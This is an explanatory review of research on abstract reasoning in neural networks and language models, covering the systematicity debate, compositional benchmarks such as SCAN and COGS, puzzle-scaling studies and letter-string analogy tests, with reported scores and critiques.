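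The rules work on vectors, which can be combined to add numbers, much as multiplying powers adds their exponents (2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷). The vector for 3 is a base vector combined with itself three times, so combining it with the vector for 4 gives the vector for 7. The method can also handle uncertainty. If the network assigns a 70 per cent probability to a panel holding three objects and 30 per cent to it holding four, it blends the two vectors in those proportions. Combining the blend with the vector for 5 then gives a 70–30 blend of the vectors for 8 and 9 in a single operation. On the most crowded layout, the method took about an hour for 2,000 puzzles, whereas an exhaustive symbolic search took 10.7 days.

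Its successor, ARLC, learns the rules instead of being given them, but each rule must fit a template in which the missing value equals the sum of up to six panels minus the sum of up to six others. Training determines which panels go in each sum. The template can even express the rule that every row contains the same three values in a different order. If the first row is 2, 5, 7 and the last begins 7, 2, the missing value is (2 + 5 + 7) − (7 + 2) = 5. ARLC has only 480 trainable parameters.

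Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning to Reason*, compared ARLC with two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3. All three received the attributes as numbers, so none had to interpret pictures. In one puzzle, the colours in the first two rows were 8, 2, 6 and 1, 0, 1, and the last row began 8, 7. The rule is subtraction and the answer is 1, but GPT-4 got it wrong. The researchers then built I-RAVEN-X, which has the same rules but ten columns instead of three and values up to 999 instead of at most 9.

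| System | I-RAVEN, all rules | I-RAVEN-X, all rules | I-RAVEN, arithmetic only | I-RAVEN-X, arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 74.2% | 45.0% | 0.4% |
| ARLC, rules learned | 98.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% | 61.6% |
| ARLC, rules written by hand | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

ARLC had trained on values below 50 and needed only a larger table of vectors to represent higher ones. Its learned rules still lost a good deal of accuracy on arithmetic. The hand-written rules lost almost none, because a correct rule, like the one for column addition, works on numbers of any size.

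The comparison is much weaker evidence about GPT-4's grasp of abstract rules. The researchers prompted the language models to return only the missing numbers, so the models had to add or subtract up to nine numbers without writing out any steps, and many people would fail at that too. ARLC had also trained on these puzzles, with a template made of addition and subtraction. Ordinary trained networks did as well as ARLC on I-RAVEN itself, and one scored 99.9 per cent. The researchers didn't try those networks on I-RAVEN-X, where any difference between a network and a hybrid should show up.

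In 2025 the same group tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both handled long rows and large values better than GPT-4 did. The researchers then simulated imperfect perception by adding irrelevant attributes and replacing each exact value with a probability distribution. On this version of I-RAVEN-X, o3-mini scored 17.0 per cent, down from 86.6 on I-RAVEN, and R1 scored 23.2, down from 80.6. ARLC fell from 98.6 to 88.0.

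Both reasoning models date from January 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. ARLC's result is easier to explain. Its designers chose vectors that can represent several possible values at once, and they specified in advance which attributes to expect and which operations might connect them. It therefore still performs very well when the numbers grow or become uncertain, but it cannot attempt a puzzle whose rule isn't based on addition and subtraction.

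## Can networks recombine familiar parts in new ways?

The best networks trained on Raven's-style puzzles can solve puzzles that combine two familiar rules in a pairing they haven't seen before. Understanding language constantly requires this kind of recombination. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Claire introduced Bill to Ann", and a child who has just learned to skip knows what "skip backwards twice" means. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether networks can do the same.

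### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case against networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol structures explain this. If the first thought is an arrangement of symbols for John, the girl and loving, then a mind that can form it already has all the parts of the second.
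3. Nothing about networks in general explains it. Depending on its links and weights, a network might represent both thoughts or only one.
4. A network can be wired up to work as a symbol system, but then the symbol system does the explaining and the network is only the hardware.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network at the level psychologists study, even if the brain is one underneath. They imagined someone who learns English from a huge phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has this gap, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought few animals have gaps like it. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably learn the reverse.

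The systematicity argument is about explanation, so a good test score isn't an answer to it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would describe it perfectly. But if every speaker turned out to have all four sentences and never just three, the list wouldn't explain why.

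Paul Smolensky rejected the third premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised networks in which "John as the one who loves" is a single feature, unrelated to "John as the one who is loved". *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes a network that combines each item's vector with a role vector, as in the earlier example of CA and AC. Both features then contain the same vector for John, and a network that can build one can build the other. Smolensky wanted researchers to develop this into a new account of mental structure, rather than treat networks as a way to implement the old one. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that John's vector isn't really present in the final sum, in the way the word "John" is present in a sentence, so it cannot cause anything.

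As Goodale and Mascarenhas point out, Smolensky accepted that symbol systems are systematic with almost no special design, while networks need ingenious design to achieve this. They also admit that one could write a symbolic grammar in which Ann may introduce people but nobody may introduce Ann, although it would be needlessly complicated. The two approaches therefore differ in how easily they produce systematicity, and experiments can show how much of it a network learns from ordinary training.

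### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions:

```
jump thrice          JUMP JUMP JUMP
jump around right    RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP
jump opposite left and walk thrice
                     LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
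```

They trained many versions of the recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time and was then the standard design for translation. The best scores depended heavily on which commands they held back:

| What is new in the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", practised only on its own | 90.3% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after practice on up to 22 | 20.8% |
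| Combinations with "jump", practised only on its own | 1.2% |

In the random test, the network did recombine familiar parts. After seeing only 4 per cent of the commands, it got about 93 per cent of the rest right. But it needed to see each word in several combinations first. "Turn left" was much easier than "jump" because the left-turn action also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network had seen it combined with other actions, whereas it had seen the jumping action only by itself. The network's vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", while its vector for "jump" was not close to any other.

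When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training set, the network's score on the remaining combinations rose to 38 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88 per cent. A learner with a rule for "twice" would not have needed these extra examples. The network's mistakes also suggest that it had no such rule. One network that had mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

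The test with "jump" is a little unfair, since the network had no evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". The test with long sequences doesn't have this problem, because training covered every word in several combinations. Part of the difficulty in that test was stopping at the right point. When the researchers gave the best network the number of actions to produce, its score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

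Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020) sets a similar test with English sentences, which a network has to translate into logical formulas. "A balloon was drawn by Emma" becomes:

```
balloon(x1) AND draw.theme(x3, x1) AND draw.agent(x3, Emma)
```

Of the 21 kinds of new sentence in the COGS benchmark, 18 put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it didn't appear in training. The other three require new structures. For example, the training data might include "the cake on the plate" only as the object of a verb, while the test uses it as the subject. Networks did much worse on new structures than on new uses of words.

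Some of that difficulty comes from the notation. In the formula above, x1 and x3 are the positions of "balloon" and "drawn" in the sentence, counting from zero. Moving a long phrase to the front changes these numbers without changing what the words mean. According to *ReCOGS* (2023), incidental details of the formulas strongly affect scores, so a low COGS score is not clear evidence that a network has misunderstood the sentence.

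### Practising on invented languages

Lake and Baroni's later paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), describes a way to train an ordinary transformer to recombine words. The method, called meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on 100,000 small tasks called episodes, each with its own invented language. In each episode, the network gets 14 examples from the language and has to interpret 10 new commands. The words change their meanings from one episode to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. The network has to infer each word's meaning from the examples and combine it with the others.

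The final test used a language like this one, in which the outputs are coloured circles:

```
dax                        RED
wif                        GREEN
lug                        BLUE
dax fep                    RED RED RED
wif blicket dax            GREEN RED GREEN
dax kiki lug               BLUE RED
wif blicket dax kiki lug   ?
```

Here "fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour between two copies of another, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it. The answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

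The 25 people who took the test answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. The network was correct 82.4 per cent of the time when the researchers sampled from its possible answers, and always correct when they took its most probable one. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of a colour. That resemblance is less impressive than the score, because the researchers had included such mistakes in the training answers at about the rate people make them.

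The method also cut errors on SCAN's "jump" test, from 99.27 per cent for an ordinary transformer to 0.22 per cent for the same design trained on episodes that shuffled the words' meanings. On the 18 kinds of COGS sentence that involve new uses of words, errors fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent. But the network still failed every item in SCAN's test of longer sequences and in the three COGS tests of new structures. Lake and Baroni explain that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the commands in the new episode are unlike the examples given with them.

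Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the limits of that resemblance. They gave 100 random commands in the same test language to a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. It got 51 of them right and 25 wrong no matter how the researchers assigned words to colours. On one command, it was right 62 per cent of the time when the colour it had to use in a new way was green, but only 16 per cent when it was yellow.

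They then changed the word for "three times" to mean other numbers. In the practice episodes, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times, and it could not copy a nine-circle answer that was among its examples. After they retrained it without rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although it had practised with three and five.

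Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on these new commands, and people might also have found some of them hard. But a person who understands "three times" and "five times" would almost certainly understand "four times". Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise conclude that the method works only in a very narrow setting. The network has clearly learned more than a list of answers, since it can interpret languages it wasn't trained on, but what it has learned is much narrower than the rules people infer from the same examples.

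### Splitting a command into smaller ones

Large language models can do well on SCAN without any special training. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a model splits a problem into easier ones, then solves them in order and uses each answer in the next step. For "jump around left twice", it first translates "jump around left" and then writes the result twice. With 14 worked examples in its prompts, one of OpenAI's models got at least 99 per cent of SCAN's longer sequences right. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, which doesn't split the command up first, it got 16 per cent right.

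However, the researchers' examples showed the model how to split commands. The model could also write repetitions in shorthand, such as "JUMP" * 3, which an ordinary program expanded, so it didn't have to write out 48 actions itself. SCAN had been public for years, so some of it may have been in the training data. Even so, the gap between 16 and 99 per cent shows that the model could already translate the parts, and that much of its trouble with long commands came from handling them whole.

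### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

By 2024, the best language models solved nearly all the problems in GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the models were reasoning or recalling similar problems. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers.

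Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered performance more than changing the names, but the size of the effect varied a lot between models. It was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest, so that model did not depend on having seen the particular numbers.

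Adding one irrelevant clause to a problem reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65 per cent. Suppose Ada picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are smaller than average. She still has 70 apples, but a model may subtract the five. Showing the models worked examples with similar distractions didn't fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems in which every detail matters. If so, they had learned the shortcut of using every number.

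"GSM-Symbolic" reports that language models solve fewer math word problems when an irrelevant detail is added, and concludes that they match patterns instead of reasoning logically. The result doesn't quite establish that, because people also tend to assume that a teacher mentions a number for a reason. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the children calculated an age.

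*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a better-controlled version of the test, which pairs each distracting clause with a harmless one that contains the same number but doesn't suggest a calculation. Any difference between the two must then come from how a model interprets the clause, not from the extra number. In a separate check, padding the problems with harmless text changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, so length alone doesn't make the problems harder.

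### Puzzles that grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models, which were supposed to be better at such problems, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

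Reasoning models did no better than ordinary language models on small puzzles and much better on medium ones, but both kinds failed completely on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at eight. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even when given the correct procedure, they failed at about the same size.

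Critics replied that the test measured how much a model can write. The models could produce at most 64,000 tokens, and a 15-disk solution needs over 300,000 if each move takes about ten, so no model could have completed one. When *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always succeeded. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, but an eight-disk solution takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is well under the limit. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized it.

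Small errors explain the failures at eight disks better. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, however long the puzzle is:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The score collapses even though the model is equally good at every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a more refined version of this idea. It labelled the disks in random order, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and asked for only the first part of a ten-disk solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves, much as a formula for accumulating errors predicted. Accumulating errors also explain why the correct procedure didn't help in the original experiment, since a model that knows the procedure can still make mistakes following it.

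If networks fail because of occasional slips in individual steps, checking each step should help. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time in a fresh prompt, and took a vote among several answers for each move.

Another of the four puzzles, River Crossing, had a more basic flaw. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with limits on who may be left with whom. With the three-person boat that Shojaee and colleagues used for larger groups, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so failure on those versions is not evidence of a model's limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable versions, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The models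 still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

Neither objection explains one result in the original paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing. If they are right, the model's familiarity with a puzzle mattered as well as the length of the solution.

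### What still fails in 2026

Large models can now handle a new verb like SCAN's "jump". They can also go beyond what they have read. As a sign of this, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) cites a proof that OpenAI released in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But long chains of dependent steps still cause failures.

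In their own experiment, Koplow and colleagues separated the length of a problem from its novelty. Each problem has a hidden formula made of randomly chosen terms. A term is a set of three of the twelve bits in an example, and it is "on" if all three are 1. Each example also comes with a list of which terms count, and is labeled by whether an odd or even number of those are on. Given the first terms and 32 examples, the model has to find the next term. To do this, it must remove the effect of the known terms from each label and find which three bits explain what remains. A random guess is right once in 220 times.

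The formulas are random, so a model can't have memorised them. Later terms need no new idea, only more bookkeeping. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code:

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
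| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The first row is good evidence that these models can apply a method to material they have never seen. The other rows show that they can't do so reliably when the method takes many steps. On average, half of the known terms count in any example, so using all 32 examples takes about 240 small checks with 15 known terms and about 2,000 with 127. A person working without a computer would probably make a mistake too, but a column-addition program is as reliable on its thousandth digit as on its first.

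In a further experiment with two smaller models, Koplow and colleagues let each model write and run a successful program, then left the program in view but stopped the model from running it again. On the next problem, both models did no better than chance. Even with the right method in front of them, they couldn't carry it out reliably by themselves.

Newer models have the same weakness on longer tasks, even when they write code. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step scenes was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its performance was much steadier when it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

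*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests models on simulated scientific investigations. GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of the single questions but only 8 of 14 investigations with eight stages, while a hand-written program solved 13. The model failed 32 times in still longer investigations. In 29 of those failures, it had not filled the notebook it could use to store its findings, and in the other three, it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of its working context.

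## Do language models make analogies or recall them?

Problems with long chains of steps mostly test whether a model can carry out a method without making mistakes. Letter-string analogies take only a step or two, so they are a better test of whether a model can find a rule. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether language models reason by analogy when they answer these puzzles or mostly reproduce patterns from similar puzzles in their training text.

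### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with university students on four kinds of analogy. They included letter strings, which 57 students tried, and a new text version of Raven's matrices, which 40 students tried. A simple matrix looks like this:

```
[2] [3] [4]
[3] [4] [5]
[4] [5] [ ]
```

The answer is 6. GPT-3 had no special training for these puzzles, but it beat the average student on both kinds. Its odds of solving a letter-string puzzle were 1.76 times a student's, so if a student had an even chance, GPT-3 had about a 64 per cent chance. On the matrices, its odds were 1.88 times a student's when it wrote the answer and 6.27 times when it chose from a list. Some students did better than GPT-3, and one got every matrix right.

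GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the puzzles that people found hard, such as matrices that combine several rules. It could often apply a rule from letters to words. For example, if abc changes to abd, then "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that nobody had ruled out memorisation. Several websites discuss letter-string puzzles, and Webb and colleagues had acknowledged that GPT-3's training data might include some of them. Webb and colleagues replied that they had invented the number matrices for their study, so those puzzles could not have been in the training data. This is a good answer for the matrices, but it doesn't address the letter strings.

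### Changing the alphabet

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) uses "counterfactual" tasks to separate skill from memory. These tasks keep the method of an ordinary task but change a convention that training text nearly always assumes. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands column addition can do both, though perhaps more slowly in base nine. GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks but worse than on the ordinary ones, which suggests that they have some general skill but also rely partly on familiar conditions.

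Hodel and West applied this idea to letter strings by shuffling the alphabet. They also made letters move two places instead of one:

```
Letters 1 to 8      x y l k w b f z
Letters 9 to 18     t n j r q a h v g m
Letters 19 to 26    u o p d i c s e

Example             x y l k    becomes    x y l b
Test                t n j r    becomes    ?
```

In this alphabet, b comes two places after k, and a comes two places after r, so the answer is t n j a. GPT-3 solved fewer than a tenth of the puzzles in four of the six types. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as on the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet.

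In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people and language models on analogy puzzles in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet had been moved, or symbols replaced the letters. They gave 14 puzzles each to 136 people, and gave 420 puzzles at each level of change and 40 with symbols to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49, GPT-4 45 and GPT-3.5 35. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models did worse when letters had moved and much worse again with symbols.

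Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models could follow the new alphabets by asking which letter came after or before a given one. In alphabets where letters had moved, GPT-4 gave the next letter correctly almost every time and the previous one 97 per cent of the time. GPT-3 gave the next letter correctly 82 per cent of the time. GPT-4 could therefore use the new order, but it still failed many of the puzzles.

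Some answers marked wrong follow a different rule from the intended one. For example, given that abcd becomes abce, someone might change ijkl to ijke by replacing the last letter with e. In a sample of wrong answers, 39 per cent of people's followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. Counting such answers as right would widen people's lead over GPT-3 but leave their lead over GPT-4 about the same.

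Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) expands the letter-string study to 263 people and adds harder puzzles. When a puzzle included a complication, such as reversing the order or treating pairs of letters as one, people's accuracy fell to 36 per cent and GPT-4's to 27 per cent. With three complications, the scores were 26 and 20 per cent. People therefore have a large advantage only on the simplest puzzles.

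The same paper reports results for number matrices in which the gap could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right. People scored 77 per cent, up from 72 on the original version. GPT-4 fell from 81 per cent to 48, although it could identify where the gap was. A model that writes from left to right may be better at continuing a pattern than at filling a gap in the middle, but the rules hadn't changed, so a solver that understood them should have coped with the moved gap.

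Lewis and Mitchell also gave GPT-4 stories like the one about Karla the hawk. In one, a mule thinks some pears look rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. The best match is a story about a girl who thinks some records look bad and wants to check, but can't afford them. In the other story, she wants the records and decides they are probably boring only after finding that she can't afford them. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first but only 13 when it came second, while the order made no difference to people.

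Lewis and Mitchell's GPT-3 scores on the original letter-string problems were similar to those Webb and colleagues reported, but their human participants did better on the simple problems than Webb and colleagues' had, so the models generally scored below people even with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's earlier advantage over people therefore depended partly on which people were tested.

### Was counting the obstacle?

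Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets mainly test counting. To see that one letter is two places after another, a solver has to find both in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, using letters at most two places apart, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time.

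They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one puzzle, "q a h v" changes to "q a h m" in Hodel and West's alphabet, and the model has to change "k w b f" in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, found that the last letter had moved forward two places, and moved f forward two places to t. Nobody had told it to write code or that positions mattered.

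GPT-4 did about as well as the roughly 200 people in the study when it used code, but got only 21.7 per cent right without it. The code-writing version scored 22.5 per cent when Webb and colleagues told it not to use code, so the improvement came from the code itself. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step helped a little, but it still did much worse than people.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), an earlier version of the reply with the same title, gives more detail on a small set of puzzles. With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 when the letters moved one place and 30 of 60 when they moved two. It failed nine of the ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by two places. In all nine, it wrongly treated the distance as one instead of using code to measure it. A newly shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same overall results, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

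The reply shows that a model that fails on a shuffled alphabet may still be able to find a relation and apply it to new material. GPT-4 could do both once it had the letters' positions. But Webb and colleagues concede that people don't need code to count the items in a list, and that language models may still rely on something like recall in other kinds of reasoning. They also say that a full explanation will require examining what happens inside the models.

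Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting, because a person can see which letter comes next without working out that p is the 21st letter of the new alphabet. They also point out that the code turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this description but think it supports their case, since people also solve unfamiliar problems by relating them to familiar ones.

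Both sides' checks on GPT-4 can be right. A model can name the next letter by finding one letter in the list and copying the one after it. To solve a puzzle, it must first work out how two letters in the example are related, and GPT-4 was very bad at judging the distance between letters. This supports Webb and colleagues' diagnosis for the shuffled alphabets. But poor counting doesn't explain why GPT-4 did worse when the gap in a matrix moved or the correct story was listed second.

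### The same puzzles in 2026

OpenAI has long since replaced all these GPT models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet test to five newer models, with 600 puzzles for each distance:

| Model | One place | Two places | Weakest type of puzzle at two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% | Extending a sequence, 93% |
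| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% | Fixing a sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% | Sorting, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% | Fixing a sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% | Fixing a sequence, 7% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5 per cent at two places, and four of the five models now score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 89 per cent at one place on its lowest reasoning setting and 99 per cent on its highest. This fits the idea that earlier models lacked a reliable way of working through the alphabet, though GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-4 in many other ways.

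The very low scores on fixing a sequence may overstate the failure, because Long and colleagues count only the intended answer as correct. Suppose "b f g h i" changes to "e f g h i", and the solver has to change "h i r k l" in the same way. The intended answer is "h i j k l", which repairs the sequence. But "replace the first letter with e" also fits the example, and gives "e i r k l". In Webb and colleagues' earlier version, all ten of GPT-4's wrong answers to puzzles of this type at two places followed a valid alternative rule.

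The test has been online for years, so some of these models may have trained on it. Long and colleagues also used only one shuffled alphabet. Even so, the best language models clearly no longer fail when the alphabet changes. The weaker ones vary so much between types of puzzle that their average scores are not very informative.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A correct answer doesn't show which rule produced it, so *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked models for their rule as well as their answer. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The puzzles are based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and are deliberately easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning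 Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91 per cent for people and 25 per cent for GPT-4.

By 2025, models had caught up with people when they received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. On first attempts, OpenAI's o3 scored 77 per cent and people scored 73 per cent. Beger and colleagues then sorted the stated rules by hand. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle is about, while an unintended rule fits the examples without capturing that concept.

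In one puzzle, the output is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least common colour values, put them in numerical order and took the second. This gave the right answer, but only because of how the colours were numbered and distributed. In another puzzle, the task is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule fits all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

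The table shows results for models that could run Python code:

| Model | Right answers, text | Share of these without a correct intended rule | Right answers, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 7 per cent of their correct answers. For another 19 per cent, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these unclassified rules had been unintended, people would have been no better than o3. That seems unlikely, but the true difference is uncertain.

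With images, by contrast, models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Gemini must have found the intended rule but given a wrong answer in at least 18 per cent of its attempts, or three-quarters of those in which it found the rule. For o3 the minimum is 11 per cent of attempts, and for Claude about 8. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. A low score on images therefore underestimates how well these models grasp the concepts, even though a high score on text can overestimate it.

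A stated rule may not be the one the model used, but it matched the model's answer grid in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. A bigger limitation is that people saw pictures while the models received numbers. People might also notice accidental patterns if they worked from rows of digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues mainly argue against treating a high score on the text version as proof of humanlike abstraction, and their results support that argument well.

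A rule that works by accident should fail when tried on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, got 63 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

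Accidental rules could cause that pattern, but so could occasional slips, which add up over ten grids as they do over the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models, and their scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Qwen did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83 per cent) and worst on counting (33), judging same or different (36) and putting things in order (40). These last three all require comparing or measuring several things, whereas position is often enough to solve the others.

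### Analogies with the physical world

In letter strings and ConceptARC, the examples and the test look much alike. Chen and colleagues designed ARCANA, a set of 200 grid puzzles, to test analogies between things that look very different. Each puzzle represents a real-world object or process as coloured cells. In one, teal cells stand for ice, red cells for hot water and blue cells for cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and both then become cold water, with the total number of cells unchanged. The solver sees only the coloured grids and has to work out the rule from them.

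The 80 undergraduates in the study gave 1,659 answers, with at least six people assigned to each puzzle. They had one attempt per puzzle, whereas each model had twelve, spread over different prompts and over text and images. A model got credit if any attempt succeeded:

| Solver | Exactly right | Right apart from minor slips |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, on average | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 51.2% |
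| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% | 8.6% |

For 93.5 per cent of the puzzles, at least two people gave exactly the right answer, so nearly all of them are solvable. The models date from late 2025 and ran on their default reasoning settings, which may have held some of them back. Newer models may do much better. One person judged all the answers, including what counted as a minor slip, but people also outscored the models under strict scoring.

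It is less clear how much ARCANA depends on analogy. People who described the right real-world source were more likely to give the right answer (a moderate correlation of 0.39), but someone might find the rule first and only then notice that it looks like, for example, melting ice. One puzzle represents Kepler's second law, which says that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a solver could get it right by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same, though only one of the six people who tried it succeeded.

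The pulley puzzles offer weak evidence that recognising the analogy can help models. Gemini recognised the pulley every time and got 67 per cent of the answers right, while GPT-5.2 never recognised it and got none right. But this is one small category, and Gemini may have been better at these puzzles in general.

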